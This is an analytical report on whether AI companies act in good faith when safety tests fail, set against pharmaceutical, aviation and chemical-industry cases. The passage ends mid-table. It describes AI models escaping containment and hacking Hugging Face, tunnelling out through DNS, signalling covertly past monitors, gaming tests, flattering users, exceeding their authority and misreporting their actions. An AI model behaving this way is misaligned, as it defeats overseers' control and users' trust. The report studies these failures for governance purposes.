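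The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that the researchers thought conveyed a positive result, and only 3 were published as negative or questionable. A doctor who read every published trial would have thought that 94% were positive, while the FDA considered 51% of all the trials positive. The published articles also made the drugs look 32% more effective overall than the full data did.

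The researchers could not tell whether companies and authors had held the papers back or journals had turned them down. Both probably happened, and the result could have come about without any one person intending it. Of the 48 trials that looked positive in print, 37 (77%) really were. Of the 23 that never appeared, 22 had bad or doubtful results. A reader needs the register to know that an unpublished trial took place, but once they know, the lack of publication is stronger evidence of a bad or doubtful result than a favourable article is of a good one.

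Authors can also choose how much of a trial to publish. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a journal article which claimed that patients taking Celebrex had fewer ulcers after six months than those taking older drugs. The article left out the data for the full twelve months, which its authors already had and which showed no advantage for Celebrex.

### Promises without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of principles and more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined whether such a programme could work when nobody punished members for ignoring it.

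The programme resembles the AI companies' safety frameworks in several ways. It specified which procedures members should have but not how far they should cut pollution, so each company set its own targets. Each company also assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. The association did not require outside checks. It could expel a company that persistently broke the rules but had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

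Lenox told The Duke Chronicle that members cut their pollution more slowly than the rest of the industry (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King and Lenox suggest this could happen because companies with poor records have the most to gain from a respectable label, and outsiders find it harder to pick out the worst members once they all have the same one. The trade association replied that it had since replaced the old codes with a modern management system, and that its new security programme included outside verification.

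Later research is divided, according to a survey by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013). *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) found that membership in Responsible Care made pollution worse, while *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same two economists, found that it reduced accidents. One possible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas the neighbours bear most of the harm from a slow leak. If so, a voluntary programme helps companies do what they already had some reason to do. King concludes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that the programmes that work tend to have outside pressure behind them and impartial checks on compliance. Responsible Care made outside certification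 compulsory in 2005.

### Tylenol

Business schools often teach Johnson & Johnson's response to the Tylenol poisonings as the opposite of such cases. In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking capsules of the painkiller, made by a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, that somebody had laced with cyanide. The company recalled about 31 million bottles nationwide, at a cost of roughly $100 million, and brought Tylenol back in packaging that was harder to tamper with. No regulator had ordered a national recall, and the known poisonings were all in one area, so the company could have chosen a narrower response.

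Recalling Tylenol was a good decision, but an easier one than Merck's or Boeing's, and a company that cared only about profit might well have made it too. An outsider had put the poison in the capsules, so Johnson & Johnson could recall them without admitting a manufacturing fault. The danger was widely reported and customers had largely stopped buying Tylenol, so the company could not have sold much of the stock it destroyed. A recall was also the surest way to save the brand, which recovered most of its market within about a year.

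The company's later conduct fits that reading. In 2009 the same subsidiary was responsible for a fault in its painkiller Motrin, some of which might not dissolve properly, and hardly anyone outside the company knew. It sent contractors into shops to buy up the affected packs without announcing a recall. The stakes for patients were far lower than in 1982, and the managers were different people, but someone who had judged the company by its response to the Tylenol poisonings would have expected an announcement.

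### What went with acting well

None of these cases is a perfect test of good faith under pressure, because in most of them nobody had written down beforehand which results would require which actions.

| Case | Standard stated beforehand | Result that failed it | Net cost of acting | Real option to do otherwise | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merck, 2000 | None for heart attacks | Open to two readings | High | Yes | Went on promoting the drug |
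| Merck, 2004 | In part: a board was monitoring safety | Clear | High, but less than the lost sales | Yes | Withdrew the drug |
| Boeing, 2012–2018 | Yes: about four seconds to react | One pilot of two | Redesign, training and possible delay | Yes | Changed neither design nor training |
| Johnson & Johnson, 1982 | General principles only | Seven deaths | Up to $100 million, less sales already lost | Yes | Recalled the product |

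Merck is the most useful comparison because the company and the drug were the same throughout. In 2004 the trial had a placebo group, and a monitoring board had seen the data and recommended stopping. Merck would have found it much harder to explain the result away, and others would have known if it had. Johnson & Johnson faced a danger that everybody could see. In the cases that went badly, the company controlled both how the evidence was interpreted and whether it was disclosed. Four cases cannot prove that this control made the difference, but the findings on antidepressants and Responsible Care also suggest that it did.

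These cases also cannot show how often companies behave badly, because people open the files after a disaster, and an engineer who quietly fixes a design after a worrying result attracts no inquiry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 companies get a bad safety result and 950 act on it. Of the 50 that do not, 10 cause a disaster that leads to an inquiry, and 5 of the 950 become famous for doing the right thing. Two-thirds of the 15 famous companies would have behaved badly, compared with 5% of all 1,000. The antidepressant study avoids this problem because it started from every registered trial of the 12 drugs, and its result was still bleak.

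The comparison with AI is imperfect. Merck and Boeing each needed a regulator's approval before their products could be sold, and researchers could later check what drug companies published against FDA records. Nobody appears to keep an equivalent register of AI developers' safety tests, so an AI company has more room to leave out bad results than Merck had. But an AI developer can add a safeguard to a model or switch the model off within hours, whereas Boeing had to reach every aircraft and pilot. This makes it easier to act on a bad result after release, but also more tempting to release first, which is a poor plan if the harm is quick or permanent.

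Some bad safety results also help an AI company advertise its model. When OpenAI announced that Astra could break into well-protected systems, it told customers as well as regulators that the model was very capable. Vioxx's higher rate of heart attacks did not make it look like a better painkiller, so AI developers' openness about dangerous capabilities is weaker evidence of good faith than openness about the heart attacks would have been from Merck. A finding that a model deceives its users or ignores their instructions doesn't appeal to customers either, so the history of Vioxx is probably a better guide to how developers would handle such a finding.

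## When have AI companies gone ahead despite weak or worrying tests?

AI companies have launched models after rushed, incomplete or unpublished safety tests, and once after some of their own testers had said that the model felt wrong. But none of the best-known cases from 2022 to 2025 shows a company launching a model that had clearly failed a standard the company had already set. In most cases, the company launched before it had a test result that could have stopped the launch.

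A company can release the same model by overriding a worrying test result or by never obtaining one. Suppose Lark, the invented company, had seen its model complete 28% of the simulated break-ins, above its limit of 20%, and launched on schedule. The engineers who ran the test would know that Lark had overridden the result. Now suppose Lark had given them only two days, enough for a single attempt at each task. They would have recorded 18%, and there would have been no bad result to override. Good faith includes looking for bad results, so Lark might deserve no more trust in the second case than in the first. But bad faith would be much harder to prove, because a company that avoids bad news leaves much the same evidence as one that is merely disorganised or in a hurry.

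### Bing's trial in India

Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and in 2021 the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft later said they had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release. In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India without the board's approval. Some of the results came from an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released.

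Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently resigned from OpenAI, told the New York Times in June 2024 that the board had learned from a series of reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely (Roose, 2024). Fortune (2023) had already reported that users in India seemed to have had trouble with the chatbot months before it became notorious. OpenAI staff also warned Microsoft against launching too early, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by TechYes. Microsoft launched the chatbot in February 2023, and within days users found that it could insult them, lie and sulk. The company quickly limited its responses.

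Microsoft's explanations changed. In 2023 it told Semafor that its tests in India, which began in late 2020, had used "earlier models". In 2024 a spokesman told the New York Times that the tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the Times article appeared, Microsoft looked again and confirmed Kokotajlo's account of the trial, adding that the board had later approved the tests.

In February 2023, Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi defended early release in general terms: "You can't build the perfect product in a lab" (quoted in NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*). He had a point, since some faults appear only when large numbers of people use a product. A small trial is a sensible way to find them if somebody is ready to act on the results. The trial in India revealed strange behaviour, but the wider launch went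 ahead.

Microsoft broke a procedural rule, and nobody has reported that the model failed a test before the trial began. Waiting for the board would probably have done Microsoft little harm. Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's safety staff, testified about the case in May 2026, during Elon Musk's unsuccessful lawsuit against OpenAI. She said that the model itself posed no huge risk but that the company needed to set strong precedents, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. The case is therefore poor evidence of how Microsoft would treat a dangerous model, but fairly good evidence that it was easy to go ahead without the board's approval.

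### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 was its first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that safety staff felt pressure to hurry through the new tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the testing began, and the testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

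OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of its preparedness team said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to do it. He also said his team had rehearsed for weeks and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. By his account, the company's leaders had agreed in April to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the tests turned up anything alarming.

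This plan made a bad result much easier to act on, as strengthening the safeguards in the spring would have done for Lark. It also makes the party less damning, because OpenAI would have had something to launch either way. But a fallback helps only if testers find the problem in time, and OpenAI had warned the advisers reviewing the results that they, too, would have little time.

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) states that, under the framework, the company can deploy only models that it rates "medium" or below for risk after safeguards. OpenAI rated GPT-4o within that limit, so it did not override its own standard by launching the model. Even the unhappy employees had expected GPT-4o to pass. OpenAI published the system card on 8 August, nearly three months after the launch, and outsiders could not examine the ratings until then.

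The Bing trial and the GPT-4o launch are weak evidence about the people now in charge of safety at OpenAI. The company has since disbanded two of its safety teams, rewritten its framework and, in February 2026, hired a new head of preparedness from Anthropic.

### From six months to a few days

After GPT-4o, OpenAI's preparedness team said, "Let's not do it again", and the company promised more time for testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to evaluate o3, a model for complex reasoning. GPT-4 had been tested for six months, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

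According to the same report, OpenAI had committed to testing fine-tuned versions of its models, which are trained further on specialised examples, to see how much they could help somebody make a biological weapon. It had reportedly done so only with older, less capable models. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, praised the commitment but said that the public deserved to know if OpenAI was not keeping it, according to Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*. Skipping a promised test is more serious than setting a short timetable, because the company can't learn whether the model would have failed.

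Former staff also objected that OpenAI tested intermediate versions of its models, called checkpoints, and then released slightly different ones. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. That may well be true, but OpenAI soon found that small changes late in training can matter.

OpenAI's main defence was that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automated tests can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, and later teams could reuse methods that GPT-4's testers had to invent. But Windows Central reports that a tester told the Financial Times that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

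As an invented example, suppose testers take 60 days on average to find a dangerous capability, with the same chance of finding it each day. They have a 95% chance of finding it within six months, but only an 11% chance within a week. If automation lets them work ten times as fast, the chance within a week rises to 69%. They would need to work about 26 times as fast for a week to be as good as six months. Automation might make them that fast on questions somebody has already written down, but it's much less likely to do so on problems nobody has thought of.

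The testing organisation METR gave evidence on the record. It had evaluated o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, before their release. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that it did the testing in a relatively short time, using only simple software to let the models carry out tasks, and that more effort would probably have drawn out higher performance. METR also found that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour.

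When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the shorter schedules, a spokesperson pointed it to the updated Preparedness Framework, a policy document that can't show how long testers actually had. A former employee told the newsletter that safety procedures were so siloed that "I could never really tell what we had promised". If other staff were equally unsure, they could have broken a commitment without meaning to.

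### The update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT for most users. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains why the company launched it. This is the most detailed account any of these companies has given of a launch it regretted, though it is the company's own version of events.

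The problem started in training, where OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more of the answers that score well. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI concluded that the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

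OpenAI then put the combined update through its usual checks. Automated evaluations of ability and behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new model with those of users on the old one, people seemed to like the update. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users and sensitive subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also tested for problems like deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a release. It had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it.

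The company also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model, which it informally calls a "vibe check". Some said this one "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of these subjective warnings, even though the evaluations and user tests looked good. It launched the update because users had responded well, and has since called that "the wrong call". It has not said who made the decision.

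The decision is easier to understand from OpenAI's position. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, estimates that the company had something like hundreds of signals to check before a release. New models often behave oddly, and a researcher who studies odd behaviour for long enough can become convinced either that it is a problem or that it isn't. A company that stopped for every vague complaint would release very little. Willison (2025), a software developer, nevertheless thought the biggest mistake was to trust the automated evaluations and A/B tests over people's judgment.

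The A/B test was a particularly bad reason to dismiss the warnings, because many users enjoy flattery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one update in ten is sycophantic. Users like 90% of the sycophantic updates and 80% of the sound ones, while testers are uneasy about 40% of the sycophantic updates and 10% of the sound ones. If the two reactions are independent within each group, an update that worries testers has a 31% chance of being sycophantic, and the chance rises to 33% if users also like it. The good result should therefore have made OpenAI slightly more suspicious. The company had also just trained the model on the same kind of approval, so the test partly measured whether that training had worked.

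By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew that something had gone wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that an OpenAI model designer had also blamed the system prompt used when the update launched, so the reward signals may not fully explain the problem.

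The case is mixed evidence of good faith. OpenAI had only general principles to judge the update by, and the update didn't clearly fail any test. Waiting would probably have done the company little harm, since ChatGPT already had a working model and OpenAI had released five such updates in about a year. That makes the decision look worse in one respect, because OpenAI took the risk for very little, but it also means the launch shows more about how the company weighed evidence than about what it would sacrifice. OpenAI withdrew the update quickly, but by then users could see the fault for themselves. Its publication of the testers' doubts is better evidence of good faith, since outsiders might never have learned of them otherwise.

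OpenAI also promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if it couldn't measure them perfectly and users liked the model. Observers can judge its future launches by that promise, though it is a loose standard.

### Reports that came late or not at all

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, on 25 March 2025. It published the model card (Google's term for a system card) about three weeks later. In 2023 Google had promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models, without saying how soon. Google said that the first release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that the documentation would follow.

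Google labelled Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental but opened it to free users of its app within days. The label would have been a good answer if it had limited the model to a few hundred people. Somebody who wanted help with a cyberattack could get it just as easily from an experimental model as from a finished one, so the label reduced neither the risk nor the public's need for information.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no safety report. The day before, the company's Grok chatbot had posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on the social network X, which xAI later blamed on code around the chatbot and not on the underlying model. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, said that the company had in fact tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. But it had not published the results, and its safety framework was still a draft. A model card appeared about six weeks after the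 launch.

Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, publicly called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible. The criticism was fair, although he worked for a competitor with a flawed record of its own. That February, according to Georgetown Law, OpenAI had launched its web research tool Deep Research before releasing the safety report.

Nobody outside Google or xAI had a record of their tests like the one the FDA kept of the antidepressant trials, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a report was late because the company was hiding a failure or because publishing was a low priority. Neither company announced a failed threshold when it did publish, which makes low priority the likelier explanation. That isn't very reassuring, because a company that puts off writing up finished tests may be even less willing to do something harder, such as delaying a model.

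### A release with unexplained changes

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the general public in July 2026, after weeks of discussion with officials in the Trump administration, including the commerce and treasury secretaries. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" during those talks but did not detail them. The changes may have fixed a serious fault or only satisfied a nervous official, so an outsider can't tell whether the model had failed a test. It is also unclear how free OpenAI was to refuse, so even a change against its commercial interests would be uncertain evidence of good faith.

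### Why so few cases involve a clear failure

| Case | Standard stated beforehand | Result that failed it | Net cost of waiting | Real option to do otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing in India, 2022 | Yes: review by the joint board | None known before the trial | Probably small | Yes |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Yes: a risk rating of "medium" or below | No | Reduced by the fallback | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | A promise to publish, without a deadline | None known | Small, for publishing on time | Yes |
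| o3, April 2025 | In part: a promise to test fine-tuned versions | None known | Lost ground to rivals | Yes |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | General principles only | Vague unease among testers | Probably small | Yes |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | A draft framework | None known | Small, for publishing on time | Yes |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Yes: the Preparedness Framework | Not disclosed | Unknown | Unclear |

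None of these cases clearly meets all four conditions, and the second is missing most often. One innocent explanation is that models before 2026 were often too weak to cross the companies' thresholds.

Shortening the tests also makes a bad result less likely, so no executive has to decide to ignore one. The company sets a launch date months ahead, the model finishes training late, and the testers get whatever time is left. Everyone may sincerely expect the model to pass, as OpenAI's staff did with GPT-4o. But a developer that wanted to know whether its model would pass would delay the launch when the model was late, so repeatedly cutting tests short is evidence about its priorities, even if there is a good excuse each time.

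The public record may also miss some of the worst cases. Staff can tell a reporter that they had a week for testing without revealing anything about the model, but test results are confidential and only a few people may have seen them. Until 2024, OpenAI also asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Roose reported that Kokotajlo refused to sign, with about $1.7 million at stake. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it dropped the clause after the terms became public.

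Even when a former employee speaks, the company can often deny the story. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* said readers hoping for dramatic allegations would probably be disappointed, and noted that Microsoft had denied Kokotajlo's only specific complaint, which was about the Bing trial in India. Microsoft later confirmed the trial.

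## What did OpenAI, Google and Meta do when models failed tests in 2026?

In 2026 the leading models became capable enough, and misbehaved often enough, that their developers could not easily ignore the test results. OpenAI interrupted training twice, released one model with restrictions and cancelled the launch of another, GPT-6.1 Astra. That cancellation is the clearest known case of a failed internal safety test stopping a launch, though it probably hurt OpenAI less than the headlines suggested.

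### The July break-in and the first pause

While OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, the models got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI locked that model away, so the company lost some research but no product.

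The company had missed an earlier warning. In late May, one of its teams noticed that an agent (a model working on its own with software tools) had reached the internet without permission and was using a message board that agents had improvised. As at Boeing, the people who saw the danger could not act on it themselves. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand what the messages meant, and the hacking tests soon resumed.

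When OpenAI learned of its role in the break-in, it stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems, then let each kind of work resume once it met new security rules. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI takes in that much in one to three hours at the revenue reported for that quarter. The research delays may well have cost far more, but the company's products stayed available and work on them continued.

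An opportunistic company would probably have paused training too. The agents had gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, so the company was protecting itself as well as outsiders. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion, and a second one would have been very hard to explain. OpenAI does not seem to have said in advance what incidents would stop its training, and it described clearer rules on who can halt a run and who can approve restarting it only afterwards. The pause was sensible, but it gives little evidence of what OpenAI would do if pausing were against its interests.

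### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's response to GPT-6 Astra is easier to judge, because the company had published the relevant threshold long before. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that the model was at the Critical level for hacking. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, after a few days of internal evaluations, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue. OpenAI's framework required a slowdown, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted, but the company still had to decide that the early evidence was strong enough to trigger it. OpenAI acted while it was still in doubt, whereas Merck had treated its doubt about Vioxx as a reason to carry on.

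OpenAI then looked for better evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks, but some of the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model, and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, Astra broke out of a well-defended web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

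On 1 September, 25 days after its first announcement, OpenAI rated Astra Critical and declared its safeguards good enough for release. The model went on sale that month, but only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking functions at first. OpenAI planned to give defenders wider access later. It also warned ordinary customers that the new checks might slow or stop legitimate work, even work with no obvious connection to security. These restrictions presumably lost the company some sales. The cost of the delay is harder to estimate because OpenAI had not announced a planned release date.

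OpenAI decided for itself that the safeguards were sufficient. When it tested whether the models could be tricked into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would have to catch the requests Astra didn't refuse, about one in twelve. The company also used the hardest tasks from the July evaluation to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the protections that customers' versions have, tried this in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, and OpenAI called it "our most aligned model to date."

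*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes a less favourable report, which the UK's AI Security Institute published on 28 September. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. It invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. These findings don't strictly contradict OpenAI's, because the two organisations tested different situations. But OpenAI chose the situations it used to reassure people, and anyone who relied on its results would have expected better behaviour than the institute found.

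Astra comes close to meeting all four conditions for a test under pressure. The main doubt is how much the company lost overall, particularly because the Critical rating also served as advertising for the model.

### Eleven days in September

On 20 September an internal research model escaped its restrictions again, on a much smaller scale. OpenAI had asked it to identify a blog post's author from clues, without using the live internet. When its search tool returned nothing useful, the model tried to reach search engines directly and failed. It then found that the system's DNS service, which looks up the addresses of websites, forwarded queries to the outside world, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). The automatic shutdown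 failed, and somebody cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and using them with tools. During the pause, it set teams of its best hacking models to look for ways out of its research environment. They found several, including previously unknown flaws in the software meant to keep agents apart, and a way for agents to signal to each other through the timing of a processor's memory. OpenAI repaired weaknesses the agents had found, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training and internal use on 1 October. It decided not to resume training the model that had escaped.

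OpenAI justified resuming training by saying that its agents had found no route to the internet that they "could easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors," in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). It did not claim that models could no longer get out. In a passage quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the company acknowledged that the agents had found weaknesses that let them reach the live internet. This could still be a reasonable standard, since perfect containment may be impossible and an escape that people can see is much less dangerous than a hidden one. But seeing an escape helps only if somebody stops it quickly, and on 20 September that had taken two and a half hours.

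OpenAI explained all this on 23 October, three weeks after training had restarted, so outsiders could not have compared the decision with a standard set beforehand. OpenAI's own agents had done the testing, and the company judged the results. It also said it would keep frontier training off the live internet until better safeguards justified wider access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* noted that the company had not said what those safeguards would be.

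Eleven days is a short pause, though it affected the models OpenAI's future sales depend on. The company could probably have fixed the DNS fault and continued. Instead, it searched for other faults first, as a company acting in good faith would. But it had already admitted to a far worse escape in July, and a third would have made it look reckless.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October in ChatGPT and Codex, its tool for programmers. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had scrapped the launch, and OpenAI confirmed the report later that day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

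One of the model's two main faults was that it went beyond what its user had authorised. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes it carrying on with a project without asking permission, and relying on outside tools when that would be unsafe. For example, a model with this fault might be asked to correct one file, but also change three others and upload the result to a website because this seems likely to help.

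The model also sometimes failed to disclose its actions accurately, and OpenAI found it more deceptive than its predecessor. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the model was trying to mislead people or just reported its work badly, but the practical result is much the same for a user who relies on those reports.

These faults compound each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model exceeds its authority in 1% of tasks and conceals this 5% of the time. Its user will miss 5 such cases in every 10,000 tasks. If a new model exceeds its authority in 2% of tasks and conceals it 20% of the time, the user will miss 40, eight times as many, even though neither rate sounds alarming.

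Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users about its work. Jain also said that safety always involves a trade-off, Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In this case, OpenAI had made progress on what it calls model laziness, or giving up when a task becomes hard. A model that keeps working on hard tasks is more useful to a customer who wants to leave it running overnight, but it is also more likely to look for a way around restrictions.

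OpenAI had seen this in July, in a model for long tasks that it was using internally. Earlier models would stop and return to the user when they met a restriction. The new one often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its closed environment. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were therefore closely related to persistence, a quality OpenAI wanted to sell, and the company could not assume that it would remove the faults without losing some of that persistence. This makes the decision more impressive than if the model had failed on something no customer valued.

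### What the decision cost

The announcement came a day before DevDay, OpenAI's annual conference for software developers, where the company might have expected to present a new flagship model. Jackson reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models in response. OpenAI also lost any extra revenue the model would have earned from October.

OpenAI gave up the finished version of GPT-6.1 Astra but could still use much of the work behind it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company kept the base model to train into later members of the GPT-6 family. It planned to find the cause of the faults and use reinforcement learning to reward better behaviour.

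Customers also did not have to wait long for a new model. On 29 September, one day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertised in its release list as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's standard price. On 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Customers therefore waited 17 to 47 days longer for a better Astra, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 Astra would have appeared.

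OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion in the autumn. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have raised that by 5% from its first day on sale, which is only a guess, the delay cost the company between about $120 million and $320 million, or less than 1% of a year's revenue. GPT-6.1 Sol may have won some of that back. The loss would be higher if large customers signed long contracts with a rival in the meantime. OpenAI's annualized revenue stayed flat in October and November, but that alone doesn't show how much the delay contributed.

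Launching the model would also have been risky for OpenAI. In the week before the cancellation, the company told the New York Times that its agents had targeted websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. It had also found more than 50 cases in which agents had posted users' images to photo-sharing sites. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. Earlier that month, Sam Altman had called for the industry to slow down. If OpenAI had released a model it knew was more deceptive than the last one, and the model had caused harm, the test results would have been valuable evidence for anyone suing the company.

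A company that cared only about profit might therefore have shelved the model as well. If 80% of committed companies and 50% of opportunistic ones would have done so in these circumstances, an observer who began with a 50% probability that OpenAI was committed should raise it to 62%. The decision is meaningful evidence of commitment, but it would have been much stronger evidence if OpenAI had made it in a quiet month.

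Jackson expected some people to suspect a publicity stunt, since warnings about dangerous AI can make a company's products seem powerful. That explanation fits GPT-6.1 Astra badly, because a model that deceives users is unlikely to attract customers. Jackson also saw signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems. If so, OpenAI had some reason to keep quiet.

### Whether OpenAI had promised to do it

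No law seems to have forced OpenAI to cancel the launch, and Jackson describes the decision as apparently unilateral. The model also worked well enough that people would probably have bought it. It is therefore easy to accept that the second and fourth conditions were met, but harder to show that the first was met, because it requires a standard stated beforehand.

OpenAI had made three loose promises that applied, in spirit, to GPT-6.1 Astra. After the sycophantic update of April 2025, it promised to treat deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. In August 2026, it said it would require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. In early September, it promised to respond to any unacceptable safety risk, if necessary by slowing or stopping development or release.

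The published thresholds that OpenAI applied to GPT-6 Astra concern a model's ability to do severe harm, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it behaved. In the published remarks, Jain referred to a "bar" but did not say how high it was or what the model scored. The public record doesn't show whether OpenAI set an exact pass mark internally weeks before or looked at the results and then decided they were not good enough. On the day of the cancellation, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its safety documentation for training runs.

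The previous model served as an informal standard. On 1 September OpenAI had told the public that GPT-6 Astra was far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope, so releasing a successor four weeks later that did worse on this point would have been awkward. This gave the company a reason to be strict, but the standard might also fall, because if OpenAI ever releases a disappointing model, the next one will be compared with a weaker predecessor.

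OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra even though its standard was so vague that nobody could have proved a release broke the company's word. Lark acted similarly when it counted its second run of tests. The vagueness therefore did less damage than it would have if OpenAI had released the model, but it is a bigger problem for predicting what the company will do next. An observer knows that OpenAI once found a model too deceptive to sell, but can't tell how deceptive the next one would have to be for OpenAI to hold it back too.

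| OpenAI's decision | Standard stated beforehand | Result that failed it | Net cost of acting | Real option to do otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in reinforcement learning, summer | General principles only | A break-in, so a failure of containment | Delays to research, less the protection of its own systems | Yes, under heavy scrutiny |
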